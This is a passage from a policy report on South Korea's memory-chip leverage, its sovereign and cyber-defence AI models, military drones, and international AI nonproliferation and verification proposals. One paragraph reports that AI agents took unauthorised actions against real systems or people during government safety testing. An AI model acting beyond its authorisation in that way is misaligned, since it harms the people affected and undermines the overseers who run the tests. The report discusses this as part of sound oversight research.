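| The two Korean companies together | 79% | 79% | 83% |

SK hynix has lost market share, but mostly to Samsung, so South Korea's total share has grown. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung took the lead between July and September, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so their ranking is uncertain.

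If South Korea stopped selling HBM, Micron could not come close to replacing it, and American companies could build far fewer AI chips. The effect would be slow, however, because chips already in data centres would keep working and chipmakers would first use up the memory they had in stock.

### What withholding memory would cost

By Bernstein's estimates, the two companies earn about $5.4 billion a month from HBM. That is less than 5 percent of South Korea's exports in November 2026, which Korea Pro's *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026) puts at a record $121.6 billion. The country could bear the direct loss of this revenue for a few months.

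Retaliation would cost far more. Chips of all kinds made up nearly 52 percent of South Korea's exports in November, and American technology companies drive much of the demand, including for chips shipped first to other countries. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports a Bank of Korea finding that much of the HBM shipped to Taiwan ends up in the United States. American customers provided 69 percent of SK hynix's revenue last year.

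Korean factories also depend on American chipmaking equipment. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York, partly with earnings from its factory in Dalian, China. The US government would not license more American equipment for Dalian, and Solidigm dropped the New York plan, according to Lee Min-hyung's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026).

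Seoul does not appear ever to have withheld memory chips from the United States or publicly threatened to. It has faced similar pressure itself. In 2019, during a dispute over history and wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials that chipmakers need. Korean factories kept running and looked for other suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

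The pressure in 2026 has come from Washington. President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that do not build in the United States, and his trade office proposed considering duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods. The trade deal between the two countries promises South Korea chip tariffs no worse than its competitors pay, but not an exemption (Stan, *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*, 2026). An American trade official told South Korea's trade minister that the United States deserved a share of the chipmakers' profits, according to an unnamed industry source in Lee Gyu-lee's *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (2026).

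Washington's many demands on Seoul suggest that the chips don't give South Korea a strong hold over the United States. South Korea may still benefit from its position, since the tariffs could have been worse without it. In July, its companies agreed to partnerships worth $950 billion with large foreign technology companies, according to Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*. These partnerships give both sides a reason to avoid a rupture and make a Korean threat to stop supplies even less believable.

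South Korea's hold on memory chips may also weaken. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM and should start mass production there in the second half of 2029. The memory layers will presumably still come from South Korea, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick has asked both companies to make memory chips in the United States as well.

### Samsung loses Mythos

In early June 2026 a few Korean organisations, including the government's internet security agency, SK Telecom and Samsung, got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The US order of 12 June blocked their access, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026). Samsung lost access even though it made about a third of the world's HBM by revenue that quarter.

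Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that South Korea should use its strength in chips to secure continued access to advanced models, because none can operate without chips. Making memory chips did not automatically exempt South Korea from the order. But Seoul had never tied its chips to access in any agreement, so the order does not disprove Lim's argument.

The reported list of countries that Anthropic admitted to Glasswing also counts against Lim's argument. It includes India, Spain and New Zealand, which make few or no advanced chips. Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, is not on it, although the list is incomplete. Friendly relations with Washington and important civilian software seem to have mattered more than a place in the chip supply chain.

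The two kinds of denial also work at very different speeds. Washington's order took effect within hours and ended after 18 days. A Korean ban on HBM would barely have begun to hurt in that time, and it would have been far out of proportion to the loss of a tool that Korean organisations had only just started to use. The threat would make more sense against a permanent cut-off that crippled Korean defences or industry, but even then Seoul would have to force two competing companies to give up their best customers.

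Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling access to their most capable models. If they do, South Korea would need an agreement with Washington or the companies to guarantee its access. Its chips could help it get one, and the best time to ask is probably before the next crisis.

### The contest to build a national model

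South Korea had begun building its own models a year before the order. In 2025 the government started a contest in which teams of companies develop general-purpose models and the weakest teams are eliminated. The original target was for the models to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

In August, the government eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies in the second round of its national AI model project, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability, and the science ministry ranked it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Both figures come from Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

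| Team | Index score | Share of Motif's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 100% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 79% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 74% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 66% | Advanced |

The best model in the world must have scored at least as much as Motif's. The three remaining teams had therefore reached at most 66 to 79 percent of the frontier on this index, well short of the target. (Index points are a rough measure, and two-thirds of the score does not mean two-thirds of the ability.)

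In the ministry's decision, benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and judges and users found Motif's model less practical. Those criteria may suit a contest meant to spread AI through Korean industry, but an army looking for flaws in software would probably prefer the more capable model.

The teams have worked with little computing power, about 768 Nvidia B200 chips each in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 each in the second. A ministry official valued six months' rent of the second batch at about 40 billion won (some $30 million) per team (안 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

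Mythos led the government to conclude that this was too small. In October it announced a separate frontier programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment that companies must match. Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so even if it succeeds, South Korea would still trail the best American models.

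A cluster of 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would equal roughly 89,000 H100s, if Nvidia's stated speed for the chip refers to calculations with 4-bit numbers, as its headline figures usually do. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026), which covers a separate state purchase, gives that speed as 35,000 trillion calculations a second, or about nine times the total processing performance of an H100. The cluster would have just over a quarter of the computing power that the US Commerce Department expected the leading clusters to have in 2026, and the Korean programme does not start until March 2027.

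The frontier's continual advance is a bigger obstacle than money. The government's share is worth less than two days of the country's chip exports in November, though that revenue belongs to the companies. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University as saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Another professor doubted that anyone would use the original project's models if the frontier programme succeeded.

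South Korea could instead download a Chinese open-weight model for free. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thinks China may eventually stop releasing them because he expects governments to tighten control over frontier models. "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he said in Lee's *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). South Korea also has the same reason as India to hesitate before using a Chinese model to search its networks for Chinese intruders.

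### A security model on 256 chips

On 16 July, Bae announced a quicker response to the June order. South Korea would train its existing models on security data to produce a specialist cyber-defence model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). The public sector would use it first.

In September the ministry chose a group of 32 companies and institutions to build a cybersecurity AI model. Naver Cloud, which was eliminated from the national model contest in January, leads the group. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the group will get up to 256 B200 chips over ten months. That support runs into the summer of 2027, so any version of the model ready by the end of 2026 will be an early one.

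By the American measure, 256 B200s have a total processing performance of about 9.2 million, less than the November rule lets a Chinese company rent abroad without a licence. They are enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a new one on the scale of Mythos.

The plan's success depends on whether specialized training can make up for weaker general ability. If hacking skill comes mainly from general coding and reasoning ability, as Anthropic's researchers think, a weaker model trained on thousands of known flaws will still miss the difficult ones. But it could do the routine work of checking government software well, and nobody abroad could switch it off.

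### Fewer soldiers, more drones

South Korea's army has a shrinking pool of potential conscripts, and chip exports will not solve that problem. The country had 332,000 men aged 20 who could be called up in 2019, and the defence ministry expects 120,000 in 2043, according to 송 (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만*. Fewer will serve as ordinary conscripts, since some fail the medical or become officers.

The number of conscripts in uniform is roughly the yearly intake multiplied by the length of service. If all 120,000 men in a year's intake served the present 18 months, the army would have 180,000 conscripts at any time. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed cutting service to 10 months and hiring more professional technical staff (Yi's *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026)). The shorter service would leave at most 100,000 conscripts, so the plan works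 only if enough people choose a military career.

The ministry wants machines to take over surveillance, transport and some strikes, while people concentrate on judgement and command. On the border with North Korea, it hopes to cut the guard force from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040. AI would watch for intruders, and mobile troops would respond. Over a border of about 250 km, the force would fall from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24. The saving depends on the software raising few false alarms, because a small force repeatedly sent out to check on deer will be in the wrong place when someone crosses.

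In June 2026 the ministry set up a joint drone headquarters and announced drone training for all 500,000 service members (Bahk 2026, *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*). The ministry calls them "drone warriors", but most will learn only the basics. This year's budget of 33 billion won is meant to provide 11,265 training drones at a little over $2,000 each.

Reports disagree on the larger target. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) says the military plans to produce 110,000 drones by 2029, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the defence minister cut that to about 60,000. Ukraine would make 60,000 in just over two days at the rate Zelensky claimed in July. South Korea is at peace, and it would be unwise to stockpile millions of drones that will soon be out of date, so its ability to expand production quickly matters more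 than the size of its stockpile. The minister wants all parts to be Korean, which would avoid Ukraine's dependence on China. South Korea has a better chance of achieving this than most countries because of its large battery and electronics industries.

South Korea also plans to field its own long-range attack drone before 2030. Its name, K-LUCAS, follows the American copy of Iran's Shahed.

Air defence is a more urgent use for AI. In December 2022 five small North Korean drones flew into the South, one close to the presidential office in Seoul, and South Korean forces failed to shoot any down. Small drones look like birds on radar, and software that tells them apart would give crews more time. South Korea's conventional air defences are good enough to export, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq have all ordered its Cheongung-II missile system. Poland bought Korean tanks, howitzers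 and light fighters in 2022. These sales keep open factories that South Korea would need in a war, but frontier AI contributes little to them.

### What North Korea learned from Russia

North Korea has recent experience of drone warfare, which the South lacks. It signed a defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and, from late that year, sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian troops in the Kursk region. By Ukrainian accounts, they lost many men to drones at first and then adapted. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said Russia was helping North Korea make its own Shahed-type drones. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the partnership, but Russia has good reason to trade technology it already has in quantity for troops and shells.

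There is much less public evidence that Russia has improved North Korea's hacking. North Korean hackers were already among the best when the treaty was signed, and open-weight models probably help them more than Russian advisers could.

Shahed-type drones would also threaten South Korea's chokepoint in memory chips. Chip factories are large, immobile and delicate, and a power cut of a few minutes can ruin many wafers. SK hynix's main Korean plants, at Icheon and Cheongju, are well within a Shahed's range of the North Korean border. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres showed that commercial AI sites can become targets. This vulnerability gives Washington another reason to defend South Korea, and a reason to keep pressing Samsung and SK hynix to build in America.

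South Korea's gap with the United States has hardly changed, because its chips bring in money and some bargaining power but have not secured access to the best models, and its own models remain well behind. South Korea is still far richer and better equipped than North Korea, but the North has probably narrowed the gap in drones with Russian help, while most of the South's unmanned forces are still only planned.

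## Safety cooperation and limits on dangerous AI capabilities

A model that can find security flaws in any browser helps the state that has it and endangers everyone that state might attack. Governments that lead in AI therefore try to keep the most dangerous abilities from reaching more states and armed groups, a policy diplomats call nonproliferation. They also want other countries to help test models and agree on limits. These aims conflict, because a state that cannot buy the best AI has reason to build its own, download an open model or stay out of agreements that seem designed to keep it behind.

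### The withheld cryptography findings

In the most recent example of withholding, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

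The two companies did share the remedy, which is to switch to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Any country can adopt these standards, and the weaknesses do not affect them because they lie in the mathematics of the older systems. Both companies plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027. A Turkish bank or an Indian ministry can also switch without knowing what the weaknesses are.

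This seems to be the least harmful form of denial, since the defence spreads while the attack stays secret. It still favours the United States. The National Security Agency is urging everyone to switch, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and a middle state that takes five years to replace its systems will use cryptography that American officials know to be weak in the meantime. Nobody has shown that the agency can exploit the findings, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

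The findings may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries also have research labs. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, but that figure compares released models, and these findings came from unreleased ones. Others will therefore probably need longer than that to repeat the work, and outsiders cannot estimate the delay well without knowing when the findings were made.

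### Denial or access with conditions

Denying a country a technology works best when it has no substitute. The United States restricted exports of its armed drones under the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Turkey and China sold theirs instead. Withholding an AI model delays other countries only until open models catch up, which takes months, and the delay is of little use unless defenders use it to fix weaknesses in their systems.

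In the backlash to the June order, South Korea and France put more effort into building their own models. Each new developer of advanced models creates another place where thieves could steal one and adds another government that has to agree to any limit. The backlash has been modest so far, since most allies asked for more American AI after June.

Suppliers can instead provide the technology in return for safeguards, such as tighter security, inspections or a promise not to pass it on. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a small bargain of this kind, which would have let a capped country double its chip allowance by giving security assurances. A supplier that attaches conditions keeps some influence over the buyer and can see more of what the buyer does.

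Conditions on access only work if meeting them brings a reliable reward. Samsung passed Anthropic's security checks and lost access to Mythos within days, along with every other foreign user. An official in Seoul or New Delhi could reasonably conclude that good behaviour does not protect access. A Chatham House paper on sovereign AI describes alignment with one superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It recommends "informed dependence", which means putting the terms into bilateral agreements, monitoring the risks and keeping a way out.

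### What the nuclear bargain can teach

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known agreement to trade access to a technology for restraint in using it. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

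Many researchers have looked to nuclear governance for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. The proposal that follows the nuclear model most closely is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and work together to keep chips from non-members.

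An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and it failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the great powers share an idea of what stability would look like. Such an agreement would also face a familiar complaint about the NPT, that it divides the world into haves and have-nots.

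Among the middle states, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear sales, so it got much of the benefit of membership without joining.

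Some states that accepted nuclear limits fared badly. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but the United States abandoned that deal in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. A government deciding whether to accept limits on AI would notice that the promises made in return for such limits have often been unreliable. Still, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved a lot, since only nine states have nuclear weapons more than half a century after it was signed.

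The physical differences between AI models and nuclear material weaken the comparison more. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a first bomb takes about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. Making either requires large plants, and a state that gives a kilogram away no longer has it, so inspectors can weigh what is left. By contrast, an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy the 320 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 in 43 minutes without removing the original. No inspector could prove that a state had deleted every copy.

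Chips are more like uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. But the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability falls each year, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays roughly the same. Chip limits also do little against a model that somebody else has already released.

The bargain would also require more of states than the NPT did. Most states that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they could not have afforded. Limits on general-purpose AI could affect banks, hospitals and schools, and governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one camp that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else, and another that sees an ordinary technological competition with no need for nuclear-style coordination. Neither camp has a clear reason to sign, because the first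 fears losing the race and the second sees little danger to prevent.

### How smaller wars raise the risk of catastrophe

Most research on AI and war deals with the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether this focus neglects other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a lesser one. They break the question into three hypotheses and test the usual assumption, that such wars matter far less as a source of catastrophe than great-power war, against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten in importance.

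| Hypothesis: these wars increase... | Main routes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of great-power war | Patrons on opposite sides, a worsening strategic environment, and battlefield testing that speeds up an arms race | Likely overall, by an unknown amount |
| The expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Skills learned in war zones, AI help with planning, and AI-assisted coordination between groups | Likely or probable, with moderate confidence in the first two routes and the least in the third |
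| The expected harm from losing control of advanced AI | Hasty deployment, AI replacing officials in weakened states, and failures that are hard to notice in a war | Possible, but the most speculative, with no attempt at a numerical model |

For the first hypothesis they multiply four terms:

P = R_conflict × R_involvement × R_escalation × (1 − R_de-escalation)

Kempkey and colleagues' formula for the rate of great-power wars multiplies four terms: the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of that pressure that diplomacy fails to contain. They assign no values to these terms, so the numbers in this example are invented. If there are 100 smaller wars, great powers back opposite sides in 20 percent of them, a quarter of those create pressure to escalate, and diplomacy contains 99 percent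 of the dangerous cases, the formula gives 0.05 great-power wars.

If AI made both involvement and escalation a fifth more common, the result would rise by 44 percent, to 0.072. If AI instead cut the success rate of diplomacy from 99 to 98 percent and changed nothing else, the result would double to 0.1, because diplomacy would fail twice as often. When diplomacy almost always works, a small drop in its success rate can therefore matter more than larger changes in the other factors.

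This bears on the best objection to the hypothesis, which Kempkey and colleagues raise themselves. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none became a direct war between the superpowers. They reply that crisis management was good, but sometimes only barely good enough. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. The record is also too short to rule out a moderate risk of escalation, though it does rule out a high one. If there were 50 proxy wars, each with a 6 percent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 4.5 percent chance that none did.

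They think AI could weaken containment by leaving less time for decisions and spreading false information during a crisis, though it could also improve early warning. A second formula covers indirect effects by multiplying the existing rate of great-power crises by the share that lead to war and by an instability factor, which is above 1 if smaller wars make the world less stable. They again judge only the direction of the effect, not its size.

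They write that India and Pakistan, one of their main examples, now have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time. That is doubtful, because in the 1971 war the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China backed Pakistan, and Washington sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. China's part in the May 2025 fighting, through its weapons and reportedly its data, was new. American pressure helped end that fighting, so a great power's involvement can also contain a crisis.

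Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. Their evidence for the spread of skills comes partly from Mexico, where drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but those reports came after the rise in attacks. Kempkey and colleagues say that people have so far carried skills but not AI knowledge out of war zones.

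All three hypotheses depend on lesser powers and armed groups getting AI capable enough to matter. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when this will happen, and if such AI spreads more slowly than they assume, the effects will come later or be weaker. They never estimate the risk of great-power war, so they cannot say whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of it. They make a good case for studying the question but a weaker case for any particular answer.

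Their caveat partly supports nonproliferation, because slower diffusion would reduce all three dangers. But containing a war between India and Pakistan also takes working relations with both governments, and refusing technology to either one harms those relations.

### Declarations on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the main attempt to agree rules for military AI, were started by two smaller countries, the Netherlands and South Korea. They produce non-binding documents that governments may endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the endorsement totals for the first two summits.

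| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

*US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's foreign ministry, 2026) has 45. With 45 signatories, support fell by about a quarter from Seoul, not by almost half as the first count suggested. The loss of both superpowers mattered more. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that some delegates said uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made countries reluctant to sign.

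Middle states were divided over signing. South Korea signed and has done the most to keep the process going, including by sponsoring UN resolutions on military AI with the Netherlands. Turkey, Ukraine and Pakistan are on the Spanish list of signatories, while India, Israel and Iran are not. Turkey gave up little by signing, since the document does not stop it from selling drones, and Pakistan signing without India likewise changes nothing on their border.

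India hosted its own AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement calling for secure and trustworthy AI. According to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), the statement contained no concrete commitments. The two summits suggest that vaguer texts attract more powerful signatories.

Even the A Coruña text left out three recommendations from an international commission of experts set up through the summits: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. RSIS adds that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Those states include India and Pakistan, so at least two middle powers sided with the great powers on this subject.

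Weapons are becoming more autonomous. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. None of the REAIM documents could have prevented the attack, but wider agreement on human responsibility would at least make it easier to identify which rule Russia broke.

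### What middle states can do about models

The easiest step is to test models jointly with other governments. Several countries have public institutes that do this, linked in an international network of which South Korea was a founding member. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos, and promised to publish advice on how to evaluate models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Shared tests would help a state such as Turkey judge the danger from a new model without paying for its own laboratory.

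Testing can itself be hazardous. Schwab and colleagues report that the British institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. Companies also decide whether to let the institutes test a model before release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on the results.

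Regulation could supply that power but rarely does yet. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined were binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so even the strictest of these laws would not have covered Israel's Lavender.

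Anton Leicht thinks this approach is a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), he urges safety advocates to focus on middle powers' national interests instead of global governance. Schwab and colleagues summarise him as arguing that the EU's law has faltered, that international agreements cannot bind a US government that regards AI development as a strategic necessity, and that middle states would do better to govern how people use AI at home.

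The main question is whether a rule made in Brussels or Seoul can change a model built in California. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give countries with strict rules more paperwork. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for large markets, because a developer would probably change a model to keep the EU's customers but might withhold it from smaller markets such as Israel or Ukraine.

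Pooling resources would get around the small size of each middle power's market. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some technological independence. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) favors small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths. Leicht has made a much more ambitious proposal, arguing in an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

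That is more than 140 times the public money in South Korea's frontier programme. The coalition would also have to decide who could use the model for war. If India and Turkey helped to pay for it, each would want a guarantee that the host country could not cut off its access, as Washington did in June. The project would create a third source of frontier AI. That would make middle states less dependent, but it would also give thieves another target and complicate any agreement on limits.

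British researchers disagree about how much diplomacy can achieve now. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to organise the middle powers, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests using Britain's G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, with the United States and China taking part. A longer Chatham House paper published in March (2026) was more pessimistic, arguing that politics and economics make coordination "close to impossible" at present, so governments should prepare plans to use after an AI crisis.

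The March paper has the better evidence so far, since the United States and China, which every plan needs, both declined to sign at A Coruña. Preparing for a crisis also takes few resources. Middle states could agree now on whom to call, which tests to trust and how to share a warning, and they would benefit even if neither power ever joined.

### Limits that chips could verify

A deeper obstacle is that states cannot easily check what happens inside each other's data centres. Inspectors who saw enough to verify compliance with a limit on AI would also see secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the means of verification into the chips.

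Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could record how much computation the chip had done and sign the record with a secret key. Records from thousands of chips could then be combined to show, for example, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase the key, and the chip could no longer produce believable records.

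The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking very large training jobs that lack a licence, or by shutting down unless its owner installs an update every three months. Whoever writes the updates would have great power over the chip, so Petrie and colleagues suggest a range of parties that could hold that authority, from the chip's owner to a group of states.

The most attractive option for a middle state is controlled deployment, in which a developer would encrypt a model so that it ran only on particular chips that the state owned and kept at home. The state could use the model privately, and the developer could not withdraw it, but the state could not copy it, pass it on or remove its safeguards. As with a shipment of uranium, the supplier would know how much it had handed over and could be fairly sure that the amount had not grown. If India's cyber agency had held Mythos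 on these terms in June, Washington's letter would not have affected its access.

Nobody has yet built a hardware guarantee system for AI chips that is secure enough for rival states to trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what that trust would require, including a shared design, inspectors in the factories and a register of AI chips. If the great powers could not agree on a design, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every chip would contain both. A country outside both blocs, as India might be, could then trust the chip as long as it believed the blocs would not conspire.

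One proposed safeguard is to take apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If an attacker slips n altered chips into production, the sample has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of including at least one.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one | What that number could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Possibly extract a protected model |
| 8 | 0.8% | Run one copy of GLM-5.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Run 125 copies |
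| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Match the number of chips in South Korea's planned frontier cluster |

Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a secret training programme but almost useless against the theft of a single model, whose weights could then spread like any others. Other checks, such as tracking shipments, would have to cover that gap. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system. Like export controls, the system would also not restrict cheap drones.

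Hardware might also help a great power make convincing promises about its own conduct. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a promise that binds a government today may mean little once AI has made that government much stronger, and that the officials who made it may leave or change their minds. They think convincing promises are hard to make if everyone is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals are uncertain about it.

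America's friends have the same problem as its adversaries. The research group Forethought proposes that middle powers use their economic and military leverage, while they still have it, to ensure that any future superintelligence would refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. Middle states would need some way to check that the model they inspected was the one in use. Hardware of the kind Petrie and colleagues describe is one of the few proposals for doing so.

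South Korea might have more say over such a system than over access to Mythos. Because the design seals a chip's memory inside the enclosure, SK hynix and Samsung would probably have to help make it, and inspectors would need access to their factories. In return, Seoul could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models. That demand would be far more believable than a threat to stop selling memory.
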